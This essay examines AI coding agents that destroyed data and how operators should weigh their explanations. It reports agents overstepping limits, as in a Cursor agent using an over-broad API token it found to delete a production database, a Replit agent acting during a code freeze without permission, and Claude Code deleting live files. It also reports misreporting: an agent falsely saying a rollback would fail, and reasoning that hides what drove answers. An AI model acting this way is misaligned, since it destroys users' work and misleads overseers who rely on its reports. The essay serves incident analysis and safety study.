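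The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login credential that didn't match. It responded by trying to delete a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a kind of password for programs, which the agent found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation, deleting the live database in nine seconds. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop the deletion.

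Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking this or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing".

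People believe confessions partly because the speaker has something to lose by confessing, and the agent had nothing to lose. Its confession was also less informative than it looks, because the rule it quoted was about git commands, and the command that deleted the database wasn't one. Nor did the agent mention the token or the backups, where an engineer trying to prevent a repeat would start. Crane worked those out himself. The changes he asked for, which he could have listed without questioning the agent, were tokens with narrower permissions, confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and backups stored away from the original data.

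Crane described the agent much like a guilty employee, but this doesn't seem to have harmed his diagnosis. The confession mainly contributed the guess about staging. If the agent had written something like "this volume belongs to staging" before it sent the command, that would support the claim, but Crane's post includes only what it wrote afterwards.

### How the data came back

Crane thought, with good reason, that the backups were gone. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. He restored a copy that was three months old and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

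The deleted data could be recovered. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane later said Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and the chief executive gave ABC News the same figure, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. But those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows a post dated the 27th, so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

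If the restoration itself took half an hour, most of the delay presumably occurred because people did not know it was possible. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who wanted a restore point from before 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A mistaken mental model of Railway's storage therefore prolonged the PocketOS outage. Some of Railway's own staff may have shared this model, which did not depend on humanising a machine.

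Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The details of the task, the mismatched credential, the confession and the harm to customers come from Crane's account. Railway says all the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane and Railway both had a stake in how people explained the incident. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI". Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company has since made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, which protects customers whichever side is right about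 the agent.

### The rollback that wouldn't work

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) used Lemkin's posts to reconstruct the exchange that followed. The agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work.

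Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The agent had been wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and Lemkin could have lost it if he had believed the agent.

When a colleague who has just destroyed months of work says that nothing can be done, she has normally checked. An operator who assumes that an agent has also checked may give up too early. But an operator who trusts the agent as she would a technical manual could make the same mistake, and Lemkin did not give up too early. The incident shows that an agent's answer can endanger recovery, but it doesn't show that humanising the agent makes people believe the answer.

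Trying the rollback was worthwhile even for somebody who mostly trusted the agent. Suppose Lemkin had thought there was a 90% chance that the agent was right that a rollback would fail, that an attempt would take an hour, and that rebuilding the data would take 160 hours. The attempt would save him a net 15 hours on average. The main precaution is to copy the remaining data first, because a rollback can overwrite newer data.

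The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to use because a log can show that the queries came back empty, but not that the agent panicked. The claim also suggests an odd remedy, since a panicking employee may need reassurance or less pressure. Blocking all changes to the database during the freeze would have kept it safe whatever state the agent was in.

Lemkin also had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea. It certainly makes the model's account less reliable as evidence, because demanding an apology strongly cues the model to write remorsefully, and this will probably affect how it describes its motives.

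Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion, but the details of the conversation come from Lemkin.

### "I broke something"

In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of his files. He had asked it to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy, so the agent first had to delete the old one.

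According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, the old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 "junctions", Windows folders that point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files. The agent wrote its own deletion script in Python, designed not to follow symbolic links, another kind of pointer. But a junction isn't a symbolic link, so the script followed the junctions to the live files. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live.

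According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent then told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." This agent stopped, although Abdelwahab had written a few months earlier that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, while people stop and ask for help. Its message was true, and telling the developer to stop was good advice, because any further work on the disk can overwrite deleted files that recovery software might otherwise have found.

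This explanation is far more useful than anything in the PocketOS confession because a developer could test it in a few minutes with a folder of dummy files. It is plausible, since Python's usual check for symbolic links returns false for a junction. The test would not show that events unfolded as described, and both news reports rest on a single Reddit post that is no longer online.

### Where the answer comes from

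A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from its context, the text available to it at that point. A coding agent's context usually holds its instructions, the user's messages, the commands it has issued and their results. When the user asks "Why did you delete the database?", the question goes at the end of the context and the model continues from there. The context may include both the deletion command and the rule against it, and the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people tend to say after a disaster.

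The agent may no longer have some of the information the operator wants. In long sessions, many agents replace older text with a summary to save space, and some drop the reasoning they wrote before earlier answers.

The model also has no separate memory of choosing a command. While it writes, it can use the internal values it calculated for the earlier text, but in a standard language model these depend only on that text. Those values would be the same, apart from rounding, if somebody else had typed the deletion command into the same transcript.

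Chance may also have played a part, because models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, favouring the more probable. The transcript would look the same whether the agent had a 3% or a 97% chance of trying to delete a volume at that point. An accurate answer to "Why?" might be that the deletion was unlikely and happened anyway, but none of the replies quoted here mentions this possibility.

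A model's stated motive may be largely a guess that any careful reader of the transcript could have made. An operator can check this easily by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion as if it were the agent responsible. If the second model gives much the same explanation, the original agent's account probably added no information beyond the transcript.

A log is better evidence than the agent's account because ordinary software records each command as it runs, whatever the model writes about it later. But logs can be incomplete, and an agent with enough access can destroy them. The files that vanished in September included git's logs. Logs are safest when stored where the agent can't write.

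An operator can also infer less about future behaviour from an agent's confession than from a colleague's. A colleague who admits to a bad mistake will probably be more careful next time, but conversations with an agent don't normally change the underlying model, and a new session may start with no trace of the last one. Even within a session, an agent may not follow an instruction it has acknowledged. Crane cites an earlier case in which an agent acknowledged a user's typed instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands.

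### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 with what the researchers could trace inside the model. They found two main pathways working in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit, using the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways gave 95.

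When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from. The method is correct, but it differs from the one the researchers had traced.

The researchers traced a simplified stand-in for the model and said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the example shows how a model can get something right but misdescribe the way it did so.

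People can also leave out what influenced them when they explain their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who favoured the right-most of several identical pairs of stockings but didn't mention position when asked why. A colleague's account of her motives can be unreliable too. An operator who trusts an agent's account as she would a colleague's may be wrong both to liken the agent to a person and to assume that people explain themselves reliably.

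### Reading the reasoning

An operator might do better to read the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted than to ask it afterwards what went wrong. Many recent models produce step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This reasoning isn't affected by hindsight, but the operator still has to work out which steps mattered.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. They took 30 reasoning texts that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving easy school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

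Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. For each question, they saw the text up to the target and how the target would have changed, and had to pick the one sentence out of four earlier ones that had influenced it. The best scorers earned a bonus.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Average participant | 29% |
| Best participant | 48% |
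| Most popular answer to each question | 40% |
| Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | 38% |
| Texts by Qwen-3 | 21% |

Agreement among participants was a poor guide to the right answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions. People who used AI often or had a technical background did not do clearly better.

The average doesn't show how much the results differed between the two models. People did a good deal better than chance on DeepSeek-R1's texts and slightly worse than chance on Qwen-3's. If they had only been guessing on the Qwen-3 questions, they would have scored around 25%, so something in those texts may have led them to choose the wrong sentences.

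One of the questions suggests an answer. It used a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model went on to something else. A more natural choice is the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

This result is less strange than it sounds, because the figure of 60 metres was also in the problem itself, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted one mention. Deleting single sentences can't reveal the influence of information that appears twice in the text. The test also measures what made the model write a particular sentence next, not what made its final answer correct. Somebody could fail the question about the sprints and still understand why the answer is 540 metres.

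For an operator, though, the important question is often what the model did next. Suppose an agent's reasoning includes "The credentials don't match" and, a little later, "Let me clean this up", and the agent then deletes something. Most readers would blame the first sentence because it looks like a reason. The second might have mattered more, and the operator can find out only by removing each sentence in turn and running the agent again.

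Other tests check whether a model's reasoning mentions what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, an operator reading the reasoning would have found a tidy argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

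These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later tried hints that took some working out (2025), and models that used them nearly always showed it in their reasoning. A model that has to write out a calculation to complete it leaves a record of that calculation. Reasoning texts may therefore be most informative about long, difficult plans, and less informative about a quick slip such as choosing the wrong volume, which could take a single line.

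All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier on tasks that put no user's data at risk, so their percentages don't apply to the agents in the 2026 incidents.

### Accounts that hold up

An agent's account can be very useful when it points to something the operator can check. In December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, Claude identified the command responsible from the log, in a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The command listed three project folders to delete, followed by `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm this by reading the command. Claude also said that `~/` had been added by accident, which the command alone can't show, but the user didn't need that explanation to know what had happened.

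Comparing several incidents can reveal more than asking an agent about one. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, and Willison (2026) quotes the findings of OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. The deletions happened most often when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox, and the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux calls this an "honest mistake", but users don't need the word "honest" to act on the pattern by turning on the sandbox.

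Agents can also help undo the damage. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer's backup was useless, but Claude Code had logged every file it had read, written or edited. He spent a few hours guiding the agent through those logs and recovered most of the files in full, though not their change history. The agent worked well here because each recovered file came from a record and he could open it to check.

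Some evidence also suggests that models can monitor their own internal states to a limited extent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the internal pattern for a concept in a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It very rarely claimed to notice a concept when none had been planted.

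Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent whether it meant to do something. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he also planted the word's concept in the model's internal states at an earlier point, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. So the model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal states, which is a real form of self-monitoring. But that check could be fooled, and the model's invented reason would then have looked like any other.

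A confession could therefore contain some information that isn't in the transcript. But an operator can't easily tell which part that is, and a 20% success rate under the best conditions is a poor basis for deciding what to do with a damaged database.

### Checking the answer

It helps to break an agent's answer into separate claims, because each kind needs a different check.

| Claim about | Example | How to check it |
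|---|---|---|
| Events | One command deleted a production volume | Compare the agent's log with the hosting company's |
| Causes | The script went through junctions into the live files | Reproduce it with dummy data, changing one thing at a time |
| Motives | The agent panicked | Look for text from before the action; often there is no good check |
| Remedies | A rollback won't work | Try it on a copy, or ask whoever runs the storage |

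Looking for a remedy usually comes first, because the chance of recovering data may not last. Even a sensible check can give the wrong answer. Crane consulted the company that ran the storage and still went more than a day without learning about the disaster backups. If nobody has found a backup, an operator should keep asking until somebody who knows the storage well can say whether one exists.

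To test a cause, an engineer can restore the agent's context to the moment before the failure and run it many times in a sandbox, with the same version of the model. If the agent had a 3% chance of deleting the volume, 50 runs would still include no deletions about 22% of the time:

$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$

She would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She could then fix the mismatched credential, or reword the rule about destructive commands, and see whether the rate changes. This is slower than asking the agent why it did it, but the result doesn't depend on the agent's description of itself.

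Such a comparison is needed even when there are logs. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was wiping his unsaved changes every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) called his evidence thorough. It included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, and he could watch a file change back when the ten minutes were up. The changes were disappearing, but the user later found that the cause was a tool he had built and left running. Closing Claude Code for ten minutes would have shown that the resets continued without it.

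## Tested remedies: training, wording and interface design

Checking an agent's account of a failure helps an operator afterwards, while training and better design are meant to help her beforehand by giving her a mental model that fits the machine. A good test of these remedies is whether operators predict the machine's errors more accurately, notice more of them or recover from them better. Researchers often measure whether people trust the machine more, which is a poor test because a remedy can raise trust in a machine that deserves less of it.

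### Practising with a machine that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether operators need to experience failures or whether hearing about them is enough. Twenty-three engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also open the system's readings to check for themselves.

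The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, about half of them used an aid that gave no alarm for two out of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The others practised with an aid that caught every fault. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled most faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

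| | Experienced misses in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The warning alone was of little use at the first silent fault. The groups were tiny (18% is two people out of eleven), but the difference at that fault is too large to put down to chance. It had disappeared by the second silent fault, presumably because the first had taught the warned group what the others learned in training. In real work, unlike in a simulator, missing the first fault may kill somebody.

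The training didn't help with the false diagnosis. Students who had experienced silent faults looked at the readings more often while the aid reported no problem (19 times a minute, compared with 14), but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, also from 2008, some of the 24 participants were exposed to false diagnoses instead, and these participants checked diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues add that in an earlier, similar experiment, false diagnoses in training did not make people more watchful while the aid was silent.

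So operators seem to learn only about the particular failures they meet. This makes training courses harder to design, because they have to cover every important kind of failure. It is also mild evidence that operators don't judge a machine as they would a person, because someone who caught a colleague sleeping through alarms would probably start to doubt his diagnoses too.

People who check more don't necessarily catch more errors, either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same kind of simulation and found that 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual speed. In a second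 experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation at the moment of decision and asked what people had just seen. Some had checked too little, some had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and others had looked at the right numbers without taking them in.

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checks. Training may still reduce it. Two of the eleven students with the better training overlooked each silent fault, which is far better than eight in ten. The students took the test straight after the training, so their results don't show how long such an advantage lasts.

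### What the manual leaves out

Studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, have followed people for longer. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One was realistic and listed the system's possible failures, one was idealised and omitted them, and one was wrong. The participants then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks.

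In his thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato reports that even wrong and incomplete mental models became more accurate as people gained experience. The idealised description produced more trust at first, but that trust fell steadily as drivers ran into limits it had not mentioned, so choosing a manual by first-day trust would have meant choosing the worst one for safety.

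Even if experience corrects the manual, the manual still matters for the first few drives and for rare failures, which experience may never reveal. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen new users who had all read the manual drove a real car with cruise control ten times. Limits that they never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. So operators can forget the parts of an accurate briefing that they need most, and the obvious remedy is to remind them of rare failures from time to time in a simulator.

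Better knowledge of the system seems to affect how drivers respond when it fails. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared drivers who used the system with drivers who didn't, 26 in all. Drivers' reactions to a failure depended on their mental model of the system, but the study found no effect of trust. With so few drivers, it could easily have missed a moderate one. Knowing a limit also doesn't guarantee that a driver will act on it within three seconds, as several of the trained drivers on the Volvo test track showed.

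### Fifteen minutes on a music recommender

Operators have another reason to understand a machine that learns from its users, because they can correct its errors. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues had 62 people use a music recommender for five days and try to improve its choices. Half first had a tutorial of about 15 minutes on how the system picked songs and used their feedback.

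The people who had the tutorial developed sounder mental models, and their models were still sounder at the end of the five days. Across both groups, the people whose models improved most were also the most likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The researchers randomised only who had the tutorial, so keen or musical users may simply have been better at both understanding the recommender and getting it to work for them.

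The short lesson at least improved people's understanding. Like the useful part of the phaser lessons, it taught them what their own actions would change. However, people notice a bad playlist within seconds, so the study tested how well they correct errors they have already noticed.

### Taking out the "I"

If humanising a machine distorts operators' mental models, making its language less human should help. This remedy is easy to implement, and several groups have worked on it recently.

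In *HumT DumT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues developed a score for how much a text sounds as though it came from a person rather than a thing, and used it to train a language model to sound less human-like. The model performed almost as well as before on standard tests, and in existing collections of users' preferences, people often favoured the less human-like replies. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), another group led by Cheng asked people to edit chatbot replies to make them less human-like, then catalogued the changes. The two projects show that developers can make a model's language less human-like and that many users won't mind, but neither measured whether people became better at spotting the system's errors.

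Small changes of wording may not reduce humanising. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which a program called itself either "I" or "the system". The pronoun made no overall difference to how human the program seemed, and it had small, sometimes opposing effects on perceived accuracy and risk. In another experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human if it was introduced as a chatbot, but not if it had a human name. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trial showed that larger design changes do affect how human a chatbot seems.

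Teaching people how the technology works may not reduce humanising either. Freire and colleagues report that after week-long programming workshops, students thought Amazon's assistant Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, but found it about as human-like as before. The workshops could still have improved students' predictions of what Alexa gets wrong, so a trial has to measure both humanising and the accuracy of those predictions.

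According to the same review, few studies vary human-like framing directly. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" still comes closest to a success. It led people to divide work better, but it may have worked as a warning.

The information a machine reports probably matters more than whether it calls itself "I". The human-like sentence "I was trained on very few snowy scenes" would direct the analyst to the right images, while the impersonal "The system detected no vehicles" would not help her.

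### Confidence, limits and modes

A display can show the operator the machine's weak spots when she needs to know about them, so she doesn't have to remember them. One option is to show the machine's confidence in each result. Suppose the analyst's software attaches a probability to every verdict, and she opens the 20 images with the least certain verdicts. If the software has low confidence on snowy scenes, the list leads her to them even if she doesn't know that snow is a problem. If its confidence is as high on snow as on everything else, the list is no better than picking images at random, and may be worse.

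A confidence score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts marked 80% are right. Freire and colleagues warn that the words a chatbot uses to express confidence are not a calibrated estimate.

Few remedies have improved as many important outcomes as the confidence display tested by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006). Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so bad advice can make things worse. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw the changing confidence stalled less often, were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's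 accuracy better.

An interface can also show how near the machine is to its limits. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee (2007) gave drivers in a simulator a continuous display of the gap to the car ahead and how fast it was closing. When the cruise control could not brake hard enough, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. They also switched the system off in advance more often when it was likely to perform poorly. Seppelt and Lee suggest that keeping drivers informed may work better than warning them at the last moment.

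A display of the current mode addresses the problem that misled the crew of flight 214. Airliners already have mode indicators, but pilots can fail to register them. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked directly at the indicator and still got the mode wrong. In Sklar and Sarter (1999), pilots who felt a vibration when the automation changed mode without a command noticed more of the changes, and noticed them faster, than pilots who had only the visual indicator. The vibration did not interfere with their other tasks, but a few hours in a simulator can't show whether pilots would learn to ignore it over a year.

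### Updates that move the errors

Even a perfect mental model goes out of date when the software changes. In the earlier batch of 100 images, 20 showed snowy scenes, and all ten errors were among those 20. The analyst has learned this pattern, so she checks the snowy scenes and catches every error. Her supplier then offers two updates.

| | Errors | Software's accuracy | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
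| Old version | 10, all on snow | 90% | 0 |
| Update A | 6, all in woodland | 94% | 6 |
| Update B | 8 of the old 10 | 92% | 0 |

Update A is the better product, but it makes the analyst and her software perform worse as a team until she notices what has happened. That may take some time, because the software now gets every snowy image she opens right.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one still gets right:

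$C = \dfrac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$

Update A scores 84/90, or 93%, and Update B scores 100%. Developers can raise the score by penalising, during training, each new error on a case the old version handled correctly. This usually reduces accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with the production-line game in which online workers decide whether to accept an AI's judgement. Partway through, an update made the AI more accurate. The workers did better than with no update when the AI's remaining errors fit the old pattern, but worse when they did not.

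This directly shows that a mental model can be sound one day and harmful the next without anyone humanising the machine. It doesn't mean that developers should always preserve old errors. The score treats all new errors alike, although a new error does no harm on an image the analyst opens anyway. It also doesn't measure whether she could learn the new pattern from a line in the release notes. A supplier should ship an update that fixes a potentially fatal error, and retrain the operators. Using a few of her checks on random images would protect the analyst from suppliers who forget to tell her about an update.

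### Sorry, for the third time

Apologies, promises and explanations are meant to repair trust after a failure. De Visser's experiments with apologies don't settle what happens when the machine keeps making mistakes.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better, depending on the group. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects by the end, and denials did worst.

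The researchers present this as a limit on trust repair. From the operator's side it looks more like good sense. The robot's mistakes followed a script, so its words had no bearing on whether it would fail again. Let $p$ be the operator's probability that a fault is lasting. If the machine apologises after every error, it is certain to apologise whether or not the fault is lasting, and by Bayes' rule

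$P(\text{lasting} \mid \text{apology}) = \dfrac{p \times 1}{p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 1} = p$

The apology should not change her estimate. Any trust it restores is undeserved, unless she had overreacted to the mistake, as people who expect perfection tend to.

An explanation can do more if it names a cause the operator can check. "The images in this batch were damaged" gives her a reason to expect the next batch to be fine, and she can open a few files to see whether they are damaged. The explanation then improves her diagnosis, whether or not it increases her trust. Esterwood and Robert measured how trustworthy people found the robot. To learn whether the explanations were useful, researchers would have to ask people to predict the robot's next mistake.

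### Tool or teammate?

The choice between these remedies is related to an older argument about what operators should take a machine to be. Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues (2004) made the case for team-like machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, starting from what people do for one another in joint work. Team members agree, usually without saying so, to keep the shared effort going and to warn the others if they can't. They are predictable enough for others to plan around, they let others redirect them, and they keep checking that everyone understands the situation in the same way. Klein and colleagues present these as hard problems for engineers and don't claim that machines of the time had solved them. They also point out that a machine that adapts more to its circumstances becomes harder for its partners to predict.

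In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that robots would succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack human-like mental models and a sense of self, that people will therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them, and that designers should look for other ways of organising people and robots. This is consistent with Nass's 1996 finding that people readily treat a computer as a teammate, since they can do so for half an hour in a laboratory and still be let down when it fails to behave like one.

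According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), Shneiderman separates the goal of emulating people from the goal of building useful applications, and thinks the tool metaphor usually suits the second better because it keeps people in charge.

Matthews and colleagues ask how each view of the machine affects disagreements with it, which matters for recovery because a disagreement is often the first sign of a failure. In their theory, an operator who sees the machine as an advanced tool treats a disagreement as a technical matter. Suppose she and her software are rating how likely an email is to be a scam, from 0 to 1. The email comes from a faked address but has flawless spelling. She gives the two cues equal weight and scores it 0.5. The software gives the address a weight of 0.8 and the spelling 0.2, and scores it 0.8. Only the weights differ,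 so testing both sets on old emails will show which is better.

An operator who sees the machine as a teammate is more likely to read motives into the disagreement, for example by thinking that the machine is being obstructive or is after her job. To compromise, she then has to believe in its good faith as well as its competence, and averaging the two scores won't settle the disagreement.

In an experiment by Matthews and colleagues, participants judged whether simulated street scenes were threatening, alongside a robot that disagreed with them most of the time. Some could question the robot about its reasons, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. The researchers expected both features to increase trust and willingness to compromise, compared with a single message about how the robot worked or a statement that it meant well. Both had the opposite effect.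 The researchers suggest that the conversation made the robot seem like a difficult teammate, whereas a tool would just have seemed fallible.

This is plausible, but hearing more of a robot's reasoning might also put people off because the reasoning is unconvincing or too long. And compromise is good only if the robot is right. If it was wrong in some scenes, the participants who refused to compromise in those scenes were recovering from its error.

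The paper describes its theory as preliminary and presents no new data. It also says that the tool view is not always better, because an operator who treats a machine as a tool may never start a conversation about its judgement, even when the machine could hold a useful one. The paper cites an air traffic control simulation in which people were more willing to accept recommendations from artificial agents that were more human-like and lower in rank. Like most of this research, the simulation measured acceptance, which is a benefit only when the advice is good.

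Separating how a machine behaves from what it is called resolves part of the dispute. Of the qualities Klein and colleagues ask of a team player, predictability and directability matter most for handling failures, and a machine can have both without seeming human. Seppelt and Lee's display used a few moving shapes to make cruise control easier to predict. The autothrottle on flight 214 would have been a better team player if it had made it obvious, for instance with a buzzer, that it was no longer holding the speed.
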